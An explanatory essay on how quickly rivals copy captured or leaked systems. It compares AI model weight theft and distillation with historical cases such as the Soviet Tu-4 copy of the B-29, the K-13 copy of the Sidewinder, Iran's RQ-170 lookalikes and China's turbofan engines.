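# How Quickly Rivals Copy Captured or Leaked AI Systems

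## What counts as copying a rival's system, and how the time is counted

Copying a rival's technology is an old practice in war and trade. Armies take captured weapons apart and build their own versions, companies do the same with competitors' products, and spies steal technical drawings. The Soviet Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 bomber, is a famous case. In the 2020s, copying became an issue for artificial intelligence too. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Yet the finished model is a computer file, and often anyone with an account can query it repeatedly.

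Published estimates of how soon a rival can match a system differ greatly, and much of the difference comes from people measuring different things. *Copying time* is the time from when a rival obtains a system, or information about it, to when it has a working equivalent of its own. *Lag* is the time from when the leader first shows a capability to when a given rival matches it by any means. The leader's *lead* over that rival is the same interval. A rival may have a very short lag because it was already halfway to the same invention when the leader unveiled it, so a short lag alone is not evidence of fast copying.

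### What a rival can get hold of

A rival gains the most by getting the working object itself, such as an aircraft that comes down in its territory or the file of a model's *weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with a little code they are enough to run it. The object shows that the design works, and engineers can measure every part of it, but they learn much less from it about how the maker produced those parts.

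Plans, such as drawings, source code and written recipes for training a model, give a rival less than a working system does. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the atomic bomb with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Plans can explain design choices that are hard to see in the finished object, but they may be incomplete, and the rival still has to build a working system from them.

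Outputs, meaning whatever the system produces when someone uses it, come below plans. A bomber's outputs teach a rival little about building bombers, but a language model's outputs are text, which a customer can collect in enormous quantities and use to train another model. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called *distillation*, and it has no close parallel among weapons.

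At the bottom of the ladder is the bare knowledge that the thing can be done. This is worth more than it sounds. In the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus has described from declassified documents, an American weapons laboratory gave three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons the job of designing one from unclassified information. They managed it, on paper. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the AI version a "four minute mile" effect: once one laboratory has broken through, the others know that the effort will pay and pour people into it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. (The clock there starts at release and stops at "close", which is not quite an equal.)

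Real thefts rarely fit only one category. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the think tank RAND, that one training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers know. Someone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Outsiders can also infer part of a model's design from its answers and response times, so outputs can provide a rough plan.

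### Using it, making more of it, building the next one

A rival that obtains a system may be able to use it, make more of it, and build the next generation. With an aircraft, these steps come in that order and far apart. A captured plane may fly within days, but only until the spare parts run out. Making a hundred more takes factories, alloys and machine tools. Designing a successor takes people who understand why the original was designed the way it was, and by then the leader has usually advanced too.

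Much of the gap between using a system and making one comes from *tacit knowledge*, the skill people gain through practice that drawings, papers and files don't convey. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definition from MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi, who describe it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Her best example is Iran's uranium centrifuges. The Iranians had the materials and plenty of written information, but a significant number of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a drop of sweat is enough to destroy a centrifuge spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute.

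The inventors of a technology can misjudge how hard it will be to build as badly as its imitators can. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

Tacit knowledge is easy to overrate, though. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost some centrifuges and "probably weeks of working time" because of the missing gloves. People can rediscover a lost trick by trial and error, and the delay depends on how many tricks are missing and how long each trial takes. If each trial means building an engine and running it until it breaks, the delay could be years.

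### How developers make and serve a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on the weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, they run the network through large amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* is the amount of calculation, and so of chips and time, that a developer has available for training, experiments or running models.

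The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Post-training* covers the later stages that turn it into a useful reasoner or agent. Developers train it on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before answering.

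The developer then decides whether to release the weights. With a *closed model*, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and everyone else sends requests through a chat window or, from their own software, through a programming interface (an API). With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines this more precisely as releasing the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Nobody can withdraw such a release, because other people will have copies.

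An open-weight release shares less than an open-source one, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses "fully open" for releases that include the training data and training code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the institute Ai2. An open-weight release such as DeepSeek's R1 leaves out the data. This matters for copying because, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data.

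### What the weights file leaves out

Manufacturing more copies is the hard middle step with aircraft, but it nearly disappears with model weights. Duplicating the weights takes about as long as copying any other large file, and the thousandth copy works exactly as well as the first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contrasts this with cheap military drones, which spread widely in Ukraine but still require production, logistics, operators and maintenance. Weights don't have to be made in a factory, though a model still needs chips and skilled people before it is much use to anyone.

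A rival that steals a weights file can therefore use a system equal to the original from the first day. It can run the model and also train it further for its own ends, which is more than anyone can do with a captured aircraft. But it still lacks the means to produce such a file itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore distinguish stolen weights, which give immediate capability, from stolen methods, which give an advantage that carries over from one model generation to the next, but only to a thief with the compute, data and engineers to apply them. They imagine a spy who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's preferences, before its inventors published it. The spy would have had no model to run, but the technique would have improved every later model that the spy's employer trained.

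Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research. If that split is typical, a rival who learns which experiments worked can avoid much of this spending, which is the strongest reason to expect copying to be fast.

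There are reasons to doubt that the saving is so large. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read everything the leaders publish and query their models. Even a company that knew a closed model's methods on the day of release would need its own training run, for which Epoch AI tentatively allows three months. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account by a company that trains open models, also warns that research reports "only show what worked". Hugging Face's own team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and had to track down a subtle bug in the code that splits the work between chips. The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", and a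 team that has trained a model every quarter has more of this tacit knowledge than a team that has only read the reports.

Copying a system's outputs also leaves a gap between the copy and the original. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a model that learns by imitation sees only the situations its teacher got into. On a long task, its own mistakes lead it into situations the teacher never faced, and it hasn't learned how to recover from them. A short test may not reveal this, so the point at which a rival matches the leader's score may be quite different from the point at which it can do the leader's work.

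### Three clocks

The remaining question is when to start counting. In an invented example, country A first flies a new bomber in January 2000, and one of them lands in country B in January 2002. B's government takes a year to decide what to do, then orders a copy in January 2003. The copy first flies in January 2005, and B has a squadron ready for war in January 2007.

| Clock starts at | Until the copy's first flight | Until the squadron is ready |
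|---|---|---|
| B's order to copy (2003) | 2 years | 4 years |
| B's acquisition of the aircraft (2002) | 3 years | 5 years |
| A's own first flight (2000) | 5 years | 7 years |

The same copy can be said to have taken "two years" or "five years" without anyone getting a fact wrong, and the two "five years" figures measure different things. Counting from the order measures how fast B's engineers worked. Counting from the acquisition gives the copying time, including any delay before the order, and this matters most to whoever has just lost an aircraft. Counting from A's first success gives the lag, which includes two years when B had nothing to copy. The seven-year figure isn't a good measure of anything, because it compares A's prototype with B's finished squadron, and a lag should compare the same milestone on both sides.

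Historians can count even longer periods than this. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli defended a comparison between Imperial Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which they dated 1890 to 1916, and China's imitation of the F-22 fighter, which they dated 1991 to 2018. Their critic, Robert Farley, objected that the battleship was a new arrangement of existing technologies and the F-22 was not. The German period begins sixteen years before Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, presumably to include the whole industrial effort, which is reasonable. By those dates the imitation took 26 years, but it took only three if counted from the launch to 1909, when Germany commissioned its first ship of the type.

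Some of these dates are harder to find for AI. Companies don't announce orders to copy a system. Acquisition by distillation has no single date, because the rival may collect answers for months. The leader may have run its model internally long before showing it to anyone. Most published AI figures therefore use the remaining clock and measure lag, which doesn't show whether anyone copied anything. For example, *How far behind are open models?* measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a given test score to when an open-weight model reaches it.

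### The copies nobody remembers

A failed attempt to copy a system has no completion date, so it drops out of any average of copying times. The average therefore shows how long copying takes when it succeeds, but not the chance that it fails. For example, Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that China had so far failed to produce the reliable, powerful turbofan engines its newest fighters needed, despite long efforts to imitate Western weapons. Any finite number of years recorded for that attempt when they were writing would have been a guess.

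*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* disputes a common assumption in its field, that latecomers can close a military gap fairly easily and quickly by free-riding on the leader's research. Well-known successes may be part of why the assumption feels natural. MacKenzie recommends that historians explain successful and failed technologies in the same way, because hindsight makes the winner look inevitable. For copying times, that means deliberately looking for stalled programmes and treating the time spent on an unfinished attempt as a minimum.

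Some successful copying also goes unrecorded, because a state that stole a model and ran it in secret would have good reason not to reveal it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that doesn't rule out thefts that were kept secret.

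## The B-29 bomber and its Soviet copy, the Tu-4

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. It first flew in September 1942 and entered combat in June 1944. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the programme cost about $3 billion, more than the United States spent on developing the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Its four-engined bomber, the Pe-8, was outdated and unreliable, and by one estimate only 32 were serviceable in the spring of 1945.

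The Soviet government requested B-29s under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies, but the United States refused. It got its first intact B-29 on 29 July 1944, when Captain Howard Jarrell ran into trouble after a raid on Manchuria and landed *Ramp Tramp* near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and didn't want to provoke it, so it interned the crew and kept the bomber. Two more arrived intact on 11 and 21 November, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The Soviets also salvaged the wreckage of a fourth B-29, which had crashed in August after its crew bailed out.

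### From the first landing to the order

Nearly eleven months passed between the first landing and the order to copy. The fullest account of this period is Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, which draws heavily on the memoirs of Leonid Kerber, an equipment specialist who worked beside the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. A naval test pilot, Semyon Reidel, learned to fly *Ramp Tramp* from the manuals found on board. He and his technicians used an English dictionary to relabel every switch in the cockpit. They began flying in January 1945, and Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, the commander of the Soviet navy, sent Moscow an enthusiastic report.

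Tupolev was designing his own long-range bomber, the "64". On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled it and started a programme to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev thought the idea foolhardy, but he had already spent years as Stalin's prisoner on an absurd charge of helping the Germans, and he took the job.

Stalin insisted on an exact copy for a sensible engineering reason. A thicker panel weighs more, the extra weight may require a stronger frame, and the stronger frame may no longer fit the parts around it. Forbidding changes spared the engineers thousands of arguments about which ones were worth making. The policy also led to pointless copying. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, oversaw the programme, and Tupolev's staff reproduced even a repair patch on the fuselage so that nobody could accuse them of disobedience. Kerber recalled that using Soviet parachutes required a senior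 general's permission.

### 105,000 parts

Of the three flyable bombers, Tupolev's team dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, grounded *Ding Hao!* as a reference, and kept *Ramp Tramp* flying for tests and crew training. Engineers measured, photographed and weighed each piece they removed, worked out what it was made of, and passed it to a team responsible for reproducing it.

For the Soviet copy, a thousand draftsmen made about 40,000 detailed drawings of some 105,000 parts, and 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the parts. Some popular accounts give 105,000 drawings, apparently confusing the two figures. CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a 2001 report on the Smithsonian's research, also gives 105,000 as the number of parts.

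Keeping track of that many suppliers was a large part of the job. Tupolev persuaded the government to make one senior official in each ministry answerable to Beria for late or poor parts. A dispatcher filled in four cards for every part on order, and the timetable covered a whole wall. A smaller or less frightened organisation might have missed the deadline by a wide margin, even with the same aircraft to copy.

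### What Soviet industry could not make

The aluminium skin was an early problem because its standard thickness on the B-29 was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres), and Soviet mills made sheet in metric gauges. Rounding up throughout would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak. Even a close copy therefore required the engineers to redo much of Boeing's structural work, calculating the load on each part before choosing a gauge. They used skin between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, and the finished aircraft weighed only about one percent more than a B-29.

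The B-29 also contained alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that were new to Soviet factories. Chemists could find out what each material was made of, but the factories still had to learn to produce it in quantity.

The electronics looked even harder to copy. Gunners on the B-29 sat at sighting stations in the pressurised cabin and controlled guns in remote turrets, while General Electric analogue computers calculated the aim. Western observers thought such a system was beyond Soviet industry, but a team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it, which surprised even Tupolev. The Soviets also built American-type radars for the Tu-4.

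Soviet industry couldn't make large enough tyres in time, so agents went abroad to buy them as war surplus. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, adds that the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brake assemblies in 1946. This should have revealed that the Soviets were copying the bomber. A German newspaper reported the copying that November, but most aviation experts dismissed the report because they thought Soviet industry was too backward.

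### The engine they didn't copy

The most important exception to Stalin's rule was the engine. The B-29 used the Wright R-3350, which was powerful but notoriously unreliable. Soviet factories had built other Wright engines under licence for years, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had developed larger ones from them. Tupolev used Shvetsov's 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK because it was related to the R-3350 and its development was already well advanced. According to *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet engine kept the American turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings.

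The Soviet Union was very lucky to have started work on an equivalent engine years before it captured the B-29. High-performance engines are among the hardest parts of an aircraft to copy, as China's later experience with jets shows. The Tu-4's short development time therefore includes almost none of the time needed to learn how to build such an engine.

The Soviets also replaced the American .50-calibre machine guns with their own 23-millimetre cannon, and fitted a different radio and their own equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The airframe, pressurised cabins and remote gunnery system followed the B-29 closely, and the Tu-4 shared some of its faults. The director of the Tupolev Museum, quoted by CBS News, said that at first the Soviet engines "caught on fire as well as the American ones".

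### From first flight to service

The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. On 3 August, three Tu-4s flew over Moscow's annual air show. Western observers assumed they were the three interned B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, which convinced them that the Soviets had copied the bomber. Tupolev had built the Tu-70 with the wings and tail of the B-29 his team had dismantled.

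The Tu-4 was not yet reliable enough for service. Propellers ran out of control, the landing gear jammed and the de-icing system failed. When an engine caught fire on one test flight, the pilot ordered his crew to jump. Nine had jumped before the fire went out and he landed the plane. Flight tests continued through 1949. FAS dates deployment to that year, while according to Smithsonian magazine the bomber became truly operational in 1948 and 1949. By 1950 the Soviets had nine regiments of 32 aircraft each, and when production ended in 1952 they had built 847.

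The table uses 1949 as the year the Tu-4 entered service. The bottom row gives the lag between the two bombers' first flights, and the lag from the B-29's first combat mission on 5 June 1944 to the Tu-4's deployment.

| Clock starts at | Until the Tu-4's first flight (May 1947) | Until the Tu-4 is in service (1949) |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin's order (June 1945) | 1 year 11 months | 3½ to 4½ years |
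| First B-29 landing (July 1944) | 2 years 10 months | 4½ to 5½ years |
| The B-29's own first flight or first combat | 4 years 8 months | 4½ to 5½ years |

The popular figure of two years is correct only for the time from the order to the first flight, which took 23 months. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses it when it writes that the Soviets produced "flyable B-29 replicas in two short years". The figure leaves out the eleven months before the order, when Soviet pilots were already studying the aircraft, and the long struggle to make the copy dependable. Counted from the first landing, the Soviets took nearly three years to produce a copy that flew and about five to produce one that regiments could use.

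Even July 1944 may be too late a date to start measuring the copying time from. A post-war defector said that the Soviets had partial sets of B-29 blueprints in 1943. If he was right, copying took around four years to first flight, though partial blueprints are far less useful than a complete aircraft.

Copying the B-29 wasn't obviously faster than inventing it. The American army ordered prototypes from Boeing in the late summer of 1940, and the first flew about two years later. The Soviets had a complete aircraft to copy and did not go much faster, though the comparison is a little unfair to them because their first Tu-4 came off a production line in a country that the war had wrecked. Having the aircraft allowed a less advanced industry to keep roughly the same pace and removed the risk that the design wouldn't work.

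### What the copy was worth

By the time the Tu-4 was ready, jets were making it outdated. The American B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through Mid-1955* (1953), a draft intelligence estimate, called the Tu-4 "obsolescent". It put the bomber's combat radius at 1,700 nautical miles (about 3,150 kilometres), too short for a standard Tu-4 to bomb the United States and return, even from the nearest Soviet bases. B-29 losses in the Korean War also showed the Soviets how vulnerable the type had become.

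The same estimate, though, listed the Tu-4 as the only Soviet bomber known to be in service that could carry atomic weapons to distant targets. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through 1957* (1954) repeated this a year later and found no sign that a Soviet jet medium bomber was in production. But the jet-powered Tu-16 began replacing the Tu-4 that same year. The copy was therefore the main Soviet long-range bomber for about five years. During that period the Soviets acquired atomic bombs it could carry, testing their first in August 1949 and dropping one from a Tu-4 in October 1951. Bases in Europe and Japan were well within the Tu-4's range, and it could reach American cities on one-way flights. That threat helped push the United States into paying for new air defences, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile.

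The programme's lasting benefit was probably to Soviet factories. Smithsonian magazine credits it with forcing Soviet aviation to adopt new materials and manufacturing techniques, but says the industry remained behind the West. Tupolev's engineers went on to enlarge the design. The Tu-85, which flew in January 1951, was more than 50% heavier than the Tu-4 and had nearly twice the range. It never entered production because the government preferred the faster Tu-95, but by then the bureau was clearly doing more than copying Boeing. Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's way of managing suppliers in the Soviet space programme.

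### The bomber Tupolev didn't build

Stalin's order arguably wasted a better aircraft. Tupolev believed that his "64" could beat the B-29 in range and payload. Its preliminary design was ready by August 1944, and according to FAS it was to carry four tonnes of bombs up to 6,500 kilometres, while the Tu-4 could carry three tonnes 5,400 kilometres. The order also ended the designer Vladimir Myasishchev's work on bombers of the same class. Copying an aircraft that was already in combat meant the Soviets would start behind, and it tied up the country's best designers for years.

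The figures for the "64" were only plans, however, and it never got past a mock-up. By 1945 it was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, the area where Soviet industry was weakest. According to Ingenium, the Soviet bomber command did not expect a home-grown heavy bomber to enter service until the early 1950s. By then it would have been competing with jets. The extra range would not have changed much either. By the CIA's figures, only a stripped-down Tu-4 with a range of about 7,400 kilometres could reach Seattle and return, and Tupolev was promising less than that for the "64".

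Weapons and Warfare describes the "64" as an attempt to match the B-29's abilities using what Soviet spies had found out, so it wasn't a fully independent design. It would still have needed pressurised cabins, remote-controlled turrets and modern electronics, which Tupolev's suppliers would have had to develop without a working American example to take apart. By copying the B-29 instead, the Soviets probably gave up a somewhat better bomber on paper for one they could have two to four years sooner. The main source for Tupolev's doubts is the memoirs of Kerber, a loyal colleague, but even he considered the Tu-4 more than a slavish copy and called it an "analog" of the B-29.

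## The Sidewinder missile, the RQ-170 drone and Chinese jet engines

Tupolev's team did not have to copy the B-29's engine because Shvetsov already had one of his own nearly ready, an advantage few copyists have. The Soviet Union had a copy of the American Sidewinder missile in service about two years after China recovered one. Iran flew a drone shaped like a captured American RQ-170 within three years, though it is doubtful how much of the original it reproduced. China could study modern Russian fighter engines from the early 1990s, but in 2018 it was still displaying its newest fighter with Russian engines.

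### The missile stuck in a MiG

In 1958 Chinese MiG-17s could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American-built F-86 Sabres, so their pilots could choose when to fight. The US Navy hurriedly modified 100 Sabres to carry a new heat-seeking missile, the AIM-9B Sidewinder. On 24 September the Sabres fired it at a group of passing MiGs, the first combat use of guided air-to-air missiles. Four days later a Sidewinder hit a MiG-17 and lodged in it without exploding. The MiG landed, and the Chinese had an intact missile. The Soviets heard about it and persuaded China to send them one.

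The Sidewinder's heat detector works with a spinning gyroscope in the nose, which stays pointed at the target's hot exhaust while the missile moves around it. Small fins near the front steer the missile according to how fast the gyroscope has to turn to follow the target. The tail fins have small notched wheels that spin in the passing air. These wheels also act as gyroscopes and stop the missile from rolling, without any electronics.

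According to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024), the Sidewinder had a much smaller homing head than Soviet missiles, and better steering and stabilisation. Its modular design also made it easy to produce and handle. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at Vympel, the bureau behind the copy, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

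The copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960. The first version in widespread production, the R-3S, followed in 1962. Its seeker took about 22 seconds to settle, twice as long as the original's. The copies were otherwise so similar to the original that when NATO forces captured some, they could swap parts between the two missiles and the result still worked.

The Soviets may have had a head start. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for them, leaked information about the Sidewinder after negotiating Sweden's purchase of it. Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the missile, says the Soviets got the plans from Wennerström. The known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China.

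China had the Sidewinder first but took much longer to copy it, and it needed Soviet help. It received K-13 technology from the Soviet Union in 1962 as part of a deal for MiG-21 fighters, and completed tests of its own version, the PL-2, in 1967, nine years after the capture. The political upheavals of those years probably added to the delay, but China was also only starting to make air-to-air missiles, while the Soviet Union already had engineers and factories making them.

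Even the Soviets moved more slowly once they went beyond copying the missile they had. In 1962 they began a radar-guided version, which entered service in 1967 with the aircraft radar it needed. This took more than twice as long as the original copy.

### Iran's flying wings

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealthy, tailless reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin built and the US Air Force flew for the CIA. Iran captured one near Kashmar on 5 December 2011. The Iranian government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it safely. The US government at first denied Iran's claims, but President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back.

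Iran has since shown two drones with the same flying-wing shape, the jet-powered Shahed 171 Simorgh and the smaller Saeqeh. Iran says both first flew in 2014, less than three years after the capture. It revealed the Saeqeh in October 2016 and had reportedly built ten of a planned fifty by 2019.

Evidence from outside Iran indicates that its copies of the RQ-170 can fly. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and Israeli officers described it as a copy of the RQ-170. The Israelis detected the drone as it approached, so the incident doesn't support claims that the copy is stealthy.

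Outside observers describe the Saeqeh as substantially different from the RQ-170, and some versions have a piston engine. This is a cheap and sensible way to power a drone, but the spinning propeller makes a stealth aircraft easier to detect on radar. Both Iranian drones can carry guided missiles, though, which the RQ-170 isn't known to do.

Photographs can show that Iran copied the RQ-170's shape, but stealth depends on more than shape. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* reports that three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface were enough to spoil the stealth of the American F-117 fighter. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who wrote that article, later argued in War on the Rocks that better radar and signal processing had left even less room for error. The three years therefore measure only how long Iran took to fly a lookalike. Nobody outside Iran can say whether or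 when it built a drone equal to the RQ-170.

Iran may not have wanted a drone equal to the Sentinel. A year after capturing the Sentinel, it said it had captured a ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone with no stealth features to reproduce. It unveiled its version, the Yasir, about ten months later and went on to export it. Cheap drones are so easy to copy that the United States has also copied one of Iran's. By December 2025, the American military had reverse-engineered the Shahed-136 attack drone and sent a squadron of the copies to the Middle East.

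### Thirty hours between overhauls

Modern fighters use turbofans, jet engines that send some of the incoming air through the hot core and the rest around it. China began work on its WS-10 turbofan in the 1980s. The designers started from the CFM56, a French-American airliner engine, and drew on an earlier Chinese project, the WS-6.

China also had plenty of other foreign engines to learn from. It had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s, and in 1992 it received its first Russian Su-27 fighters, powered by the AL-31 engine. It later obtained a licence to produce the aircraft, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it and make some of the key materials. In 2004 China broke the licence agreement to build its own version, the J-11. At one point the Chinese engines for the J-11 reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Su-27's.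 China spent about $22 billion from 2010 to 2015 on developing an engine for its combat aircraft, but the Gillis found that the country was still struggling in 2019.

Lovell and Farley (2018) concluded that access to a foreign engine does not immediately enable a country to build one as good. They also described a newer Russian engine that China bought with its Su-35 fighters. Russian sources said its core was nearly impossible to reach without breaking it.

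American analysts also accuse China of stealing technology it could not buy. Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), said that China had focused on acquiring jet engine technology "almost more than anything else". If he is right, the long delay came even though jet engines were a top priority.

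### What a turbine blade doesn't reveal

The hardest parts to copy are the blades of the high-pressure turbine, just behind the combustion chamber. aakash's *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* says each blade sits in gas hotter than lava while rotating faster than a Formula One engine at its limit. The gas is hot enough to melt the metal, so the blade survives only because of how its makers cast, cool and coat it.

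Ordinary metal is a mass of small crystals. Under heavy load at high temperature, it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Engine makers avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy. They pour the molten alloy into a ceramic mould on a chilled plate and lower the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow, but a narrow spiral passage near the base lets only one through to fill the mould. If the mould moves too fast or the temperature is uneven, stray crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped.

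The blade also has to be hollow. A delicate ceramic core inside the mould forms winding channels in the metal, and workers dissolve the core with chemicals after casting. If the core shifts slightly during casting, one wall comes out too thin. When the engine runs, cooler air flows through the channels and out of tiny holes, then spreads over the blade as a protective film. A thin ceramic coating on the metal also keeps out heat, and it must stay attached while the blade expands and shrinks on every flight.

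A rival who has a blade can cut it open, measure the channels and identify the alloy. But the rival can't learn from the blade how fast the maker lowered the mould, how the furnace temperature varied, how workers prepared the surface for coating, or how many blades inspectors rejected. Engine makers gather this information over years of casting blades and finding out why they fail. According to the Gillis' article in The Diplomat, American fighter engines have used single-crystal alloys since the 1970s, so their makers have a long record to work from.

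A rival can work out the missing figures by experiment, but each experiment is slow. A blade that looks perfect may fail after several hundred hours, and the only sure way to find out is to run it. aakash argues that this cancels China's usual advantages in skilled labour, capital and rapid expansion of production. The defence publisher Janes thinks reliability has probably been China's main obstacle to getting military engines ready for production.

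### Chinese engines in 2025 and 2026

China eventually made the WS-10 work. Chinese media reported that the country built 266 of them for the J-11 between 2010 and 2012. In 2016 China merged 24 aviation subsidiaries into a single engine company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China’s W-15 engine to power J-20 stealth fighter jet nearing completion?*. The J-20 stealth fighter first appeared in public with Chinese engines at the 2021 Zhuhai airshow, according to *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A later version of the WS-10 also powers the J-10C, which has only one engine and so no backup if it fails.

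China wants to power the J-20 with the WS-15, a more powerful engine that first ran in 2006. It should let the fighter supercruise, meaning fly at supersonic speed for long periods without the afterburner, which uses a lot of fuel. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) cites reports that prototypes have produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust and that the target is 40,000. The best versions of the WS-10 reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000.

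A prototype of the upgraded J-20A reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A whose exhausts looked like those of the WS-15. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) noted that the aircraft was in yellow primer, which usually means a production or acceptance flight. Yet the two J-20As that Newdick identified at Zhuhai in December 2026, both from an operational unit, still had WS-10s. He writes that it's unclear how many WS-15s are in service. The engine may still have problems, or the air force may have decided that the latest WS-10 is good enough.

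A Chinese commentator quoted by Li said on state television that the J-20's domestic engines already allow it to cruise at supersonic speed. The effort China is still putting into the WS-15 gives some reason to doubt that claim.

The Chinese engine took 17 years to go from its first run to a reported flight in its intended fighter. That is slow, but development was also slow in the United States, the leader. The South China Morning Post says that American companies spent more than 12 years developing prototypes of the F119, the engine of the F-22 stealth fighter, before it first flew in that aircraft in 1997. The American figure includes years of design work before any engine ran and the Chinese figure doesn't, so the real difference is larger than five years.

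### Has copying become harder?

The time from getting hold of the original to having some kind of copy differs enormously between these cases.

| Copy | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet K-13 | China recovers a Sidewinder, September 1958 | Limited Soviet service, 1960 | About 2 years |
| Chinese PL-2 | China recovers a Sidewinder, September 1958 | China completes its tests, 1967 | About 9 years |
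| Iranian Saeqeh | Iran captures the RQ-170, December 2011 | First flight by Iran's account, November 2014 | Nearly 3 years, to a lookalike |
| Chinese WS-10 | First Su-27s arrive with Russian engines, 1992 | J-20 with Chinese engines appears in public, 2021 | About 29 years |

The WS-10 figure would be about 18 years if we counted to 2010, when production was under way, but an engine can be in production long before pilots trust it.

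In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the Gillis explain such differences by arguing that weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that imitation has lost much of its advantage. They argue that imitation is worthwhile only if the copier can fairly easily acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skills, and if the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date.

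They think complexity has undermined both conditions. They write that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. (These figures depend heavily on how a component is defined. The B-29 already had some 105,000 parts in the 1940s.) Every added component can interfere with the others, so problems grow faster than the number of parts. Factories have also become more specialised. Car makers could switch to aircraft in the First World War, but no commercial company today has machine tools as precise as those that make military jet engines. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its own milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

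Know-how that single inventors once held is now spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could bring only a small part of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, it had few records and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

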